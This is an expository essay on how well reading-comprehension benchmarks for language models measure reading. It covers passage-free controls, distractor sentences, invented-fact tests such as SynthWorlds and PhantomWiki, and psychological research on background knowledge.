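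Three graduate students answered the questions to check that the measures apply to people. Without passages, they got 92% right on the 100 questions where the passage-free model was most certain and 32% on the 100 where it was least certain. The passage raised their accuracy by about 70 percentage points on the questions with the highest mutual information, and by less than 25 on those with the lowest. Some of the questions were written for schoolchildren, who are far less educated than the graduate students and may not have the same general knowledge.

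Both measures can mislead because they depend on how certain the model is, not on whether it is right. In the RACE story about Alice Brown, who hands back a letter because she has already read the signs on its envelope, a model without the passage may well give the highest probability to a wrong option, that she had no money. If it gives that option 0.7, and then gives the right answer 0.97 with the passage, the mutual information is 1.1 bits, the same as if the passage had confirmed a correct guess. A tester who relied on the two measures alone might discard one of the best questions in the test. Comparing the probability of the right answer before and after reading would avoid this. That probability rises from 0.1 to 0.97 in the Alice Brown case but only from 0.7 to 0.97 when the guess was correct.

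On three tests with four options per question, the model's average score without the passages was more than double the 25% expected from blind guessing. On RACE++, which adds college-level questions to RACE, it got 57.3% right without the passages and 85.0% with them. The figures were 68.5% and 84.5% on CosmosQA, which tests everyday reasoning about short texts, and 51.8% and 69.8% on ReClor, a set of graduate-level logic questions.

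Part of this success could have come from quirks of a particular test, such as right answers tending to be longer. But the version trained on RACE++ without passages still scored 54.0% on CosmosQA, so it had learned something more general. Ruling out David also uses language, since it requires knowing what "sister" means and which names are male. A machine that succeeds without the passage did not need it, but may still have understood something.

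These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the model succeeds by reading. After removing lucky guesses, it could answer about 43% of the RACE++ questions without the passage (*m*) and 80% with it (*s*). Let *u* be the share of questions it can answer by reading. If success at reading is independent of success without it, then *s* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*, which gives a *u* of about 65%. This figure is only an illustration, because the independence is doubtful and the two versions of the model had different training, but it suggests that the published score exaggerates how much the model gets from the text.

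### Closing the gap by design

A test can be designed so that the passage-free control cannot beat chance. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, ran their system on transcripts of 200 speeches, each for or against a controversial proposal, and had it decide which side the speaker took. The collection contains equal numbers of speeches on both sides of every topic, so knowing the topic does not help, and the system scored exactly 50% without the transcript. Winograd schemas use the same method.

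With the transcript, the system scored 65.0%, although it could not take in a whole speech and its input stopped about halfway through. When Raina and colleagues gave it only the first fifth of the text, it scored 64.5%, and with only the last fifth it scored 52.5%. Speakers tend to announce their side at the start, so the test required very little of the text, even though nobody could pass it without any. On RACE++, by contrast, accuracy rose steadily with the share of the passage that the system received.

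### What newer models already know

As language models have stored more knowledge, they have weakened reading tests that earlier models did poorly on without the text. MuSiQue, released in 2021, contains questions that combine facts from several documents, such as where a named person's spouse was born. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) points out that MuSiQue was meant to be unanswerable without the documents, and that researchers still use it on newer models that can answer without them.

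*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Without any documents, the model had an F1 of 26.1% on MuSiQue, and 42.8% and 47.3% on two similar tests, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA. When a strong search program supplied documents, the scores rose to 44.8%, 60.6% and 73.3%. The model therefore reached 58% to 71% of its assisted scores from memory. With a weaker search program, it did slightly worse on 2WikiMultihopQA than with no documents.

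The assisted scores also depend on whether the search finds the right documents, so the difference does not measure reading alone. But a team that improves its search program or its model's reading and reports only the final score cannot know what the model would have scored without reading anything.

Smaller models know less, so they can answer fewer questions without the passage. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports results without passages for four versions of OLMo, an openly available family of models. The largest version tested has 13 billion parameters. The four models answered between 2.4% and 5.8% of the original SQuAD questions, so SQuAD still largely passes the no-passage control for them.

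On SQuAD 2.0, the same four models scored between 52% and 56% without the paragraphs. These scores probably mean little, because a model that declined every question would score about 50%. About half of the questions in the evaluation part of SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the paragraph, and the models had instructions to reply "unanswerable" where appropriate. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the scores ranged from 36% to 61%, and random guessing would get about half right. Scores without the passage are meaningful only when compared with what a test-taker could get by guessing or declining.

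Testers can prevent a model from answering from memory by using texts newer than the model. *OKBench* (2025) describes a program that writes multiple-choice questions about the latest news. People answered 10% of the questions correctly before reading the article and 100% afterwards. That is close to an ideal result on the passage-free control, but it lasts only until the next generation of models trains on the same news. Given the article, models with more than about 3 or 4 billion parameters also came close to full marks. Ruling out memory does not by itself make a reading test hard enough to separate good models from mediocre ones.

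### The record of January 2018

In January 2018, two AI systems outscored people on exact match in SQuAD, and the result was widely publicised. A system from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44% and one from Microsoft scored 82.65%, compared with 82.30% for humans. Fortune reported the result in *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published by Alibaba, called SQuAD one of the world's most challenging reading tests.

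The human score does not show how well good readers do when they try their best. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) explains that the researchers encouraged online workers to spend about 24 seconds on each question and paid them about six cents per answer. When a question asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one person answered "Edinburgh" and two others answered "Scottish Parliament building". This disagreement lowered the human score even though nobody had misread the text. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, told Full Fact that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the questions.

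The systems had an advantage here, because they had trained on tens of thousands of SQuAD answers and could learn how much text the workers usually marked. Alibaba's margin of 0.14 percentage points was also tiny. The official score is based on roughly a tenth of SQuAD's questions, so the margin comes to a little over a dozen questions. Full Fact quotes one of SQuAD's creators as saying that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder".

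The systems were certainly using the text, since they could not have answered many of the questions without the paragraph, as Kaushik and Lipton's control confirmed later that year. But none of this shows that they were matching words. Finding out how they used the text takes a different experiment, which keeps the passage but changes something in it.

### Distracting sentences and scrambled text

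Robin Jia and Percy Liang had run such an experiment a few months before the record, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They ended each SQuAD paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One paragraph describes John Elway leading the Denver Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence describes a quarterback called Jeff Dean who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

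To make such a sentence, a program changes the names and numbers in the question, invents an answer of the right type and combines the two into a statement. People then correct the grammar. The new sentence does not contradict the paragraph, and a careful reader will see that it concerns a different player, number and game. A leading system of the time switched its answer from Elway to Dean.

When Jia and Liang added to each paragraph a sentence written to resemble the question, the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%. When they instead added strings of words that did not have to form a sentence, the average for four systems fell to 7%. Word matching explains this well, because a system that selects the part of the paragraph most similar to the question will select text written to resemble it. The results do not prove that these systems only matched words, since a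 person in a hurry may also be misled by such text. But a system that identified who did what in each sentence should have lost far less.

In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2020), Saku Sugawara, Kentaro Inui and colleagues took ten tests, including SQuAD 2.0 and RACE, and removed information that a reader ought to need. They then gave the altered passages to a strong language model.

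A model given only the content words, such as nouns and verbs, still reached 89.2% of its original score on average. When the words within each sentence were shuffled instead, it reached 78.5%. Shuffling might turn a sentence about Jefferson's gift to the library into "books Jefferson his library the gave Thomas". Readers normally use grammar to work out who gave what to whom, but they can do without it here because Jefferson is the likely giver and the books are the likely gift.

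Most of the questions the model got right in this experiment did not require grammar, so its score could not show whether it knew any. A model that can answer from shuffled words might still use grammar when the sentences are intact. A tester would want to keep the questions the model could answer only from intact sentences. For example, shuffling "Ford pardoned Nixon" makes it impossible to tell from the words alone who pardoned whom.

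Crude word matching does not work on every benchmark. In *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021), a program that compared the meanings of individual words in the passage and the options got 27.3% of 800 RACE questions right, barely better than chance. RACE's weakness is thus nearly the opposite of SQuAD's, since simple matching works poorly on it but its answer options reveal a lot about which one is correct.

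Researchers continue to find that misleading text lowers scores. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, easily make mistakes when given distractions such as irrelevant documents, fragments of unrelated conversations and texts that only look relevant. Part of its remedy is to train models on examples that contain such distractions. If this works, the models become more useful, but the control becomes less informative, because a model can learn to recognise a typical decoy without reading any better.

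In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a language model got 35.09% of questions right on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, when it was given documents that contained the answers. Accuracy fell to 22.81% when the documents included a passage that conflicted with the right answer, and to 24.56% when they included one written to mislead. These percentages match 20, 13 and 14 right answers out of 57, so the sample may have been very small. A model that gets only about a third right with good documents is also a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026. And a conflicting passage tests something different from the sentence about Jeff Dean, because a reader may understand two documents that disagree and still believe the wrong one.

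Answering without the passage is therefore the better established weakness in recent models, and it should get worse as they store more facts. It is less certain how much the best models still depend on word matching, because the large drops of 2017 were in systems that nobody uses any more, and newer studies often mix reading failures with uncertainty about which source to trust.

### Deciding first what a reader should know

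Removing bad questions does not ensure that the remaining ones cover what matters. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues argued in 2020 that test makers should first write down what somebody should know after reading the text, and only then write questions that check it. Test makers, they said, had usually collected whatever questions workers or teachers happened to write, or looked for kinds of question that were difficult for machines.

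For stories, their list covers place, time, cause and motive, and they call it a "template of understanding". A tester fills it in for each story. In the story about the letter, the tester would trace the letter from the mailman to Alice Brown and back under place, and record under time that she looked at the envelope before she refused to pay. Under cause, the tester would explain how signs on an envelope could tell her that her fiancé was well. Under motive, the tester would explain that she claimed to have no money to get the news for free, and that the gentleman paid because he believed her.

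Each entry then becomes one or more questions. The questions will expose an inconsistent picture of the story, such as when a system correctly answers why Alice returned the letter but also answers that she opened it first. Dunietz and colleagues tried questions of this kind on a leading language model of the time and concluded that existing systems could not understand stories in this sense.

Filling in the template takes skilled work for every passage, and the template suits stories much better than, say, an article about conservation law. People may also disagree about motives that a story only implies. The template addresses coverage but not the other problems. A question about motive can still have one sensible option and three implausible ones, so a tester would need to run the passage-free control on these questions too. If the passage is about real people and events, a model may also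 be able to fill in much of the template from its training data.

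## Tests built on invented or altered facts

The most direct way to keep memory out of a reading test is to write about things that no system can have learned. A tester can change the facts in a passage about real people, or make up the people as well. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) do both in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*. They start from the true sentence "Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights" and ask what she fought for. In the altered passage, Wollstonecraft fights for immigrants' rights, which contradicts a model's stored knowledge. In the invented passage, the Zogloxians fight for women's rights, and the question is about the Zogloxians, about whom the model has no stored knowledge.

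The Library of Congress story happens to be a slightly altered passage, since its count of Jefferson's books differs from the Library's own. Replacing names with codes brought the CNN and *Daily Mail* questions closer to invented passages, although the events remained real.

### Altered passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used a program to alter many passages. They took questions from Natural Questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers, and the program replaced each occurrence of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

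To measure this, the researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is how often it then gives the original answer to the altered passage, and *p*<sub>s</sub> is how often it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

M = p<sub>o</sub> / (p<sub>o</sub> + p<sub>s</sub>)

The model was T5, which Roberts and colleagues had used for closed-book questions. It seldom gave the substitute more than half the time, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and otherwise gave a third answer, usually a wrong one. The first two figures give a ratio of about 29%. The ratio was 27.1% for test questions whose answers had also appeared in the model's training questions, and only 1.5% for those whose answers had not. When the answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters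 to at least 50% at 11 billion.

A further experiment suggests that the model could find answers in the text but had not been trained to rely on it. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training questions, the ratio on familiar questions dropped from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on ordinary, unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%. In the original training, the passages had come from a search program and often lacked the answer, so training often rewarded the model for ignoring them.

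Some of the altered passages were also bad English or nonsense. In one, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter. In another, the Spanish name "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird". People judged 98% of a sample of original passages fluent but only 84% of the altered ones. They found the intended answer 91% of the time in the originals and 82% of the time in the altered versions.

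Longer texts are harder to keep consistent when a fact is changed. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025. The tester would then also have to edit the article on Beethoven, because it suggests that the two might have met in 1787.

### Following a text and understanding it

Basmov and colleagues object more fundamentally that an altered passage tests both whether a model understands the text and whether it follows the text over its memory, and that the score mixes the two. If a model reads that Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights and answers "women's rights", it may have misunderstood the sentence, or it may have understood it and relied on what it had learned before. An invented passage avoids this conflict between text and memory.

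The test compares true, altered and invented passages using 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory. Each question has one sentence of each kind, and each sentence is written in six forms, making 900 sentences in all. Only the plain form answers the question, so the model should reply "None" to the other five.

| Form | Invented example | Results on invented sentences |
|---|---|---|
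| Plain | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights | Nearly perfect |
| Negated | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights | Mostly good, except for Mixtral |
| Doubtful | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights | Much worse for most models |
| Possible | The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights | Very much worse for all models |
| "If" clause | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, their society might have become more equal | Very much worse for all models |
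| "Would" clause | If their society had been progressive, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights | Very much worse for all models |

The models were two versions of GPT-3.5, along with GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. In about 95% of ChatGPT's errors on invented sentences where the correct answer was "None", it ignored the "not", "might" or "if" and answered "women's rights".

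On the altered sentences, by contrast, GPT-3.5 scored below 70% even when they were plain statements, and so did GPT-4 with one of two versions of the instructions. The alterations hardly affected GPT-4 with the other version, or LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. On plain altered statements, 93% of the models' errors were refusals to answer, and 7% were answers from memory, such as "The Euro" after a sentence saying that Germany's currency is now the Deutsche Mark. A model that refuses has probably registered that the sentence conflicts with its memory, which it could hardly do without taking the sentence in.

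On the "might" and "if" forms, where "None" is correct, most models did better with altered sentences than with invented ones. They answered "None" because the content contradicted their memory, and that happened to be the right answer. Altered passages can thus make a model's understanding look worse than it is on one kind of sentence and better on another, which strongly supports the objection.

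The scoring of the "might have" sentences is open to question. A person who reads that the Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights could sensibly reply "women's rights, possibly" when asked what they fought for. The conditional sentences are better evidence, because they imply that the Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. Telling the models to use only the text raised most scores, and asking them afterwards whether the text supported their answer raised most of them further, but the "might" and "if" sentences remained the hardest.

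All of these models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. The design would work on any newer model that has not been trained on the sentences.

### One set of facts under two sets of names

If a model fails on an invented passage, the question may just have been too hard. To check, a tester needs to know how the same model does on an equally hard question about real things. Gu and colleagues therefore wrote every document and question in SynthWorlds twice, once with real names and once with invented ones.

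The researchers took a connected set of 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts in three parts, such as "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver". A language model then invented new names for the people, places and organisations. Each new name had to suit the type of thing, so a river got a river's name, and related names had to stay related. For example, Vancouver became Metronis, and George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, became Altheon Metronis. The new names were not supposed to hint at the originals, as "Torioka" would for Tokyo. The researchers also moved all dates forward by 39 years.

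Next, a language model wrote more than 6,000 encyclopedia-style documents from the renamed facts. The invented version came first because a model describing Austria may add details about Vienna that it learned in training, but it has learned nothing about an invented country. Replacing the invented names with the real ones then produced a second set of documents with the same sentences.

Each question in the 1,200 pairs requires combining two to four facts from different documents. One asks "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" and the paired question asks the same about Derek Veylan. The reader has to find the birthplace in one document and the origin of its name in another. The answer is George Vancouver in the real world and Altheon Metronis in the invented one.

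The knowledge advantage gap is the difference between the two scores:

KA = P(real) − P(invented)

P(real) is the model's score on the questions with real names, and P(invented) is its score on the matching questions with invented names. Gu and colleagues tested six models, and the table gives F1 scores on the questions for four of them. In the columns headed "with documents", the model received ten documents, including all those it needed.

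| Model | Closed-book, real | Closed-book, invented | KA | With documents, real | With documents, invented | KA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 | 1.6 | 15.5 | 66.4 | 76.7 | −10.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 73.6 | 82.8 | −9.2 |

The closed-book columns clearly confirm that quiz scores depend on stored facts. Changing the names lowers the scores from around 20 to almost zero, even though the questions keep the same structure and nearly the same words. In the formula *s* = *k* × *u*, renaming sets *k*, the share of questions for which the model has the facts, to zero, so the score must be zero however well the model handles the wording.

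A closed-book quiz can miss how well a model understands text. GPT-5-mini scores 0.2 on the questions about invented things without the documents and 90.1 with them, so the wording of the questions did not cause its low score. GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b tie at 21.6 on the closed-book questions with real names, but they are more than seven points apart when given documents about invented things.

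Nothing in these results suggests that memory inflated the reading scores. If a model fell back on memory whenever it failed to find the answer in the text, it should score higher with real names than with invented ones. The formula for that case is *s* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*, where *u* is the model's success at reading and *m* is its success from memory. Taking GPT-5-mini's 90.1 as *u* and 21.6 as *m*, the formula predicts a score of about 92 with real names, but the actual score was 88.1. For gpt-oss-20b the prediction is about 81, and the actual score was 66.4. The calculation is rough because F1 scores are not exactly shares of questions.

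It is less clear why the gap should reverse. Gu and colleagues think that stored facts distract the model from the text. That fits what Longpre and colleagues found with altered passages, although here the text and the model's memory mostly agree. GPT-5-mini's two-point difference could be chance, but the differences for the other three models are too large for that.

The names themselves may also affect scores. The document about the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg mentions the Hugo Award for Best Novella, the Locus Award for Best Novella, the Hugo Award for Best Novel and several others with similar names. In the invented version, most of these awards have names less like one another, such as "The Literary Lantern" and "The Prose Pursuit", which are harder to mix up. A real person or place may also have several accepted names, and a model that uses one missing from the answer key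 gets a lower F1 score.

### Where real names still help

The gap remains when the model has to find the documents itself. With a single search, GPT-5-mini's gap was 25.4 points, larger than in the closed-book setting. The search program, which used a language model to index the documents, put 56% of the needed documents in its top five results when the names were real and 45% when they were invented. Letting the model alternate between searching and reasoning reduced the gap to 16.2 points.

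A second task supports the same conclusion. The model starts on one page, such as Geoffrey Hinton's, and has to reach another, such as Ryan Reynolds's, by clicking on links. Each of the six models succeeded more often with real names. When it could see only the links, GPT-5-mini reached the target in 50.8% of cases with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. When it could also read the pages, the figures were 52.3% and 30.6%. In 48% of its steps with real names and only the links, its written reasoning mentioned something it had not seen on any page. In one such step, a model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels.

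Stored facts thus help a model decide where to look much more than they help it read what it finds. A tester who wants to measure reading should supply the documents, because familiar names again give the model an advantage when it has to search.

### What renaming leaves in place

The comparison is fair only if the two versions differ only in stored facts. Gu and colleagues distinguish facts about named things, which renaming should make useless, from general knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors or that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Understanding the invented documents still requires general knowledge, which human readers also use. For example, Derek Veylan is still a person who was born in a city, and the text doesn't have to explain what a city is.

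The researchers renamed everything that Wikidata writes with a capital letter, so "oxygen", "dog" and "einsteinium" kept their names. A document saying that einsteinium was named after an invented scientist would reveal who the scientist is, so they removed such documents. They also told a language model that each invented document described something real in disguise, asked it to guess what, and removed every document it identified. This check is strict because test-takers would not get that hint, but a stronger model might recognise documents that this one missed. The page for Mumbai, renamed "Crescendo", says that the city belonged to one state until 14 August 1986, which is 39 years after the eve of Indian independence.

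Renaming also removes slightly too much information. Readers can no longer tell that an award is for novellas when "Hugo Award for Best Novella" becomes "The Storyteller's Legacy", or that an encyclopedia is about military subjects when the Sytin Military Encyclopedia becomes "the Factoid Fount". The shifted dates mean that the text describes Silverberg's counterpart receiving a prize in 2043 in the past tense. This will seem odd to anyone who knows roughly what year it is, so it partly reintroduces the conflict that Basmov and colleagues wanted to avoid.

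None of this seems likely to explain a closed-book gap of 20 points. But one or two confusing names per document could be enough to explain the small differences between the versions when the documents are supplied.

### Simple sentences and long chains

Invented texts tend to be dull. Gong and colleagues built PhantomWiki, a program that creates a small world of fictional people, with families, friends, jobs and hobbies, and writes an article about each person. It fills in fixed templates to produce sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer. The hobby of David is birdwatching." The researchers also tried using a language model to write the articles, but it introduced factual errors, and they wanted every answer to be certain. A separate logic program works out the answers from the facts.

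Gu and colleagues consider such templates too simple to test reasoning in realistic settings. Their own documents read better and appear to be accurate. Two researchers checked 798 facts against 28 of the documents and found that the documents expressed 98.8% of the facts and contradicted none. But these texts are still lists of facts in paragraph form. For example, Mumbai "functions as the state capital" and "is also recognized as a locality". Nobody in them wants anything or deceives anyone, as Alice Brown does in the story about the unpaid letter, so they can't support questions about motives.

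The questions are hard even though their language is simple. One from PhantomWiki is "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" The articles list only close relatives, so a model has to find a nephew by looking for a sibling's son. Four models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, averaged no more than about 52% when given all the articles for a set of 50 people. Their scores were nearly perfect on questions that took one or two steps and fell close to zero by around 15 steps.

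These failures come from losing track of a long chain of relations, since each sentence is so easy that a model is unlikely to misread it. Few people could follow 15 steps without pencil and paper, so a low score on PhantomWiki is weak evidence of poor reading in the ordinary sense. Basmov and colleagues used even shorter texts, but the difficulty lay in the meaning of "if" and "might", so failures on those texts do concern language.

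### Models trained in fictional worlds

The strongest argument for PhantomWiki is that it has no fixed set of questions to leak. The tester publishes the program and generates new people for each test, which takes about three seconds for a world of 1,000 people. Gong and colleagues argue that this makes PhantomWiki resistant to memorization, but they left checking this to later work. SynthWorlds could also be renewed often, since making it cost $372 in language model fees.

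A model cannot have stored facts about newly invented people, but it can have practised on thousands of similar fictional worlds, and developers now have a reason to give it that practice. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on PhantomWiki and other generated puzzles, with all the necessary text supplied. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for correct answers. The models improved on new fictional worlds, including on questions with more steps than any in training. They also improved on tests about real things. Training on PhantomWiki increased the F1 scores of the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, by 56% to 131% on those tests, relative to its scores before training.

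Not every kind of training works like this, so practice can raise a model's score without making it a better reader. The same researchers also trained models to imitate worked solutions to generated arithmetic word problems. The table shows the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters on new problems of the same kind and on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from Wikipedia paragraphs.

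| Training | Generated arithmetic problems | HotpotQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 59.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 77.4% | 57.6% |
| Rewards for right answers | 85.3% | 66.6% |

After imitation, the model scored nearly six times as high on the generated problems but was no better at answering questions about real text. These were arithmetic problems, not reading tests, but the same caution applies to any test built from templates. Nobody could have told from the scores alone, 77.4% and 85.3%, that only one of the two models had learned something general.

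In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained models to search PhantomWiki's articles for themselves, then tested them on SynthWorlds. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, had a knowledge advantage gap of 8 points. Training on questions about the real world widened the gap to 11 points, while training in the fictional world nearly closed it. The fictional training raised the model's score with real names from 17.7 to 34.6, and raised its score with invented names even more, from 9.9 to 34.2. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini also improved on both versions, but its gap grew from 7.0 points to 8.4.

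The gap thus depends partly on how a model was trained and is not a fixed measure of how much it has stored. Practising on fictional families did not make Qwen2.5-3B forget any facts about the world. The model presumably learned to look things up instead of guessing, which is what most users would want, but a gap of zero no longer shows that remembered facts could not help it answer.

In one version of the experiment, models trained on fictional worlds learned a bad search habit. The researchers added conditions to the questions, such as "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?" The models stopped breaking these questions into steps and copied the whole question into the search program, which could find the right article from its unusual details. This habit made them worse at searching for answers about real things. They were again relying on word matching, although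 in a test where memorized facts could not help. Because the program generates the same kinds of question for every world, replacing the people does not stop a model from learning this shortcut. A tester would also have to change the questions and the sentence templates, and check the scores against passages that people have written.

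## Whether comprehension can be separated from knowledge

With an invented passage, readers can't draw on what they know about particular people and places, but they still have to know what a river, a job or a parent is. It is disputed whether any comprehension test could do without this general knowledge. In the UCLA report *Benchmarking Text Understanding Systems to Human Performance*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (1990) give two small examples that show the difficulty. They used the examples to explain how they sorted the questions in a reading test for schoolchildren and computer programs.

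The first example is a line from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", "the slithy toves did gyre and gimble in the wabe", and the question is where the toves gimbled. Anyone who knows English grammar can answer "in the wabe" without knowing what a tove is. In the second example, Joe and Fred drive to Fred's cabin on Lake Minnetonka and go for a swim before dinner, and the question is where they swam. No sentence gives the answer. To work out that they swam in the lake, a reader must know that people swim in water and that lakes contain it.

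Butler and colleagues point out another difference between the questions. The first can be answered from a single clause, while the second requires the reader to connect "they" with Joe and Fred in the previous sentence. A machine that gets the second question wrong may lack knowledge about lakes, or it may have failed to make that connection.

The "Jabberwocky" question requires about as little knowledge as a reading question can, and it is a poor test of comprehension. A reader who answers correctly has only repeated words from the line, and could not say whether the toves were indoors or whether gimbling is tiring. Even the answer "in the wabe" is partly a guess. The phrase has the same form as "in the evening", and the reader takes the wabe to be a place because the question begins with "where".

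### What a reader adds to the text

The psychologist Walter Kintsch made the reader's own knowledge central to his theory of comprehension. In *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (1988), he proposed that readers understand a text in two steps. The words first call up a loose collection of associated knowledge, much of it irrelevant. The parts that fit together then reinforce one another, and the rest fades.

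In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson distinguish the textbase a reader can form, which represents the meaning the text expresses, from the situation model, which represents the situation the text describes. A reader usually needs prior knowledge to build a situation model, the highest level in the scheme that Sugawara and colleagues adapted for machines.

They illustrate the difference with two sentences about the heart. Blood flows from the atria down into the ventricles through openings in the walls, and these openings are called valves because they open in one direction, like trapdoors. A reader with only a textbase could repeat this and say that it is about valves, but could not draw correct conclusions about how the heart works, such as what a leaking valve would do. Those conclusions require picturing a heart with two halves, each with an upper and a lower chamber. Some readers already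 know this, and others can learn it from an earlier part of the same text.

Inferences also differ in whether they depend on outside knowledge. After reading "Fred parked the car. He locked the door", people conclude that Fred locked the car door, because they know that cars have doors. If Fred is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Tim, they can conclude that Fred is taller than Tim without knowing anything else about the three. A test could ask only for inferences like the second, as PhantomWiki nearly does with its questions about the nephews of friends. But Kintsch and Rawson regard many of the inferences in reading as simple retrieval of what the reader already knows, so such a test would leave out much of what readers do.

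Other psychologists give knowledge a smaller role. In the Simple View of Reading, a reader needs to recognise written words and understand spoken language, and background knowledge is not a separate component. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* argues that tests based on different theories may measure different skills. (The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name.) A follower of the Simple View can treat differences in background knowledge as a flaw in a test, while a follower of Kintsch sees using that knowledge as part of the skill.

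### The baseball experiment

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with American pupils aged about 12 to 14. In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) first gave 624 pupils a multiple-choice test about baseball. Teachers read the questions aloud so that weak readers would not be at a disadvantage. Recht and Leslie then chose 64 pupils and divided them into four groups of 16 by reading ability and knowledge of baseball. The good readers had scored above the 70th percentile on a standard comprehension test, and the poor readers below the 30th. The same cut-offs on the baseball test separated pupils who knew the game from those who did not.

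Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning of a baseball game between the Milwaukee Brewers and the Detroit Tigers. After each of its five parts, the pupil moved wooden players around a model field to show what had happened, then retold it in words. Later the pupil summarised the whole account. To score the retellings and summaries, the researchers divided the text into 197 ideas and counted how many the pupil mentioned.

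| Pupils | Correct moves on the model field (of 40) | Ideas retold (of 197) | Ideas in the summary (of 197) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers who knew baseball | 31.4 | 131.5 | 35.3 |
| Poor readers who knew baseball | 27.5 | 113.8 | 30.4 |
| Good readers who did not | 18.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 |
| Poor readers who did not | 13.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 |

Poor readers who knew about baseball retold about two thirds more than good readers who did not. Reading ability had no statistically significant effect. Recht and Leslie concluded that knowledge of a subject can compensate for generally poor reading.

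Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn (2020), in *Some context on context*, call the experiment "fatally flawed". The researchers had left out poor readers with weak vocabularies to avoid problems with word recognition, so the pupils who struggled most were missing. With only 16 pupils in a group, the experiment could easily miss a modest effect of reading ability, and failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. The critics also say that anyone could have predicted the effect of baseball knowledge.

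The conclusion is right, but the claim that good and poor readers did not differ is too strong. Recht and Leslie tested the effect of reading ability on eight measures together, and the result narrowly missed significance. Their published figures allow the same kind of analysis for the retelling alone. The F statistic for reading ability is about 7.2, and chance would produce one at least that large roughly one time in a hundred. The F statistic for baseball knowledge is 83. Picking one measure out of eight makes this evidence look stronger than it is, but reading ability probably did matter. It added about 19 ideas to the retelling, compared with about 64 for baseball knowledge.

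The pupils could not have known beforehand what would happen in this half inning, so a passage-free control would not have revealed a problem with the test. In the formula *s* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*, the share *m* that test-takers can answer from memory was close to zero, but *u*, their success at reading, depended on what they already knew. Inventing new names for the teams and players would not have removed this dependence, because the pupils needed to know about innings and bases rather than about the Brewers.

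An older experiment by Bransford and Johnson, which Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn consider better evidence, shows that a person can know every word of a passage and still not understand it. People heard a passage about balloons that might pop, a sound that would not carry to the correct floor and a string that could break. It made little sense to them unless they had first seen a picture of a man serenading a woman at a high window through a loudspeaker held up by balloons. Those who saw the picture first understood and remembered more than those who saw it afterwards. So people need the right background while they hear or read a text, and a tester can supply it.

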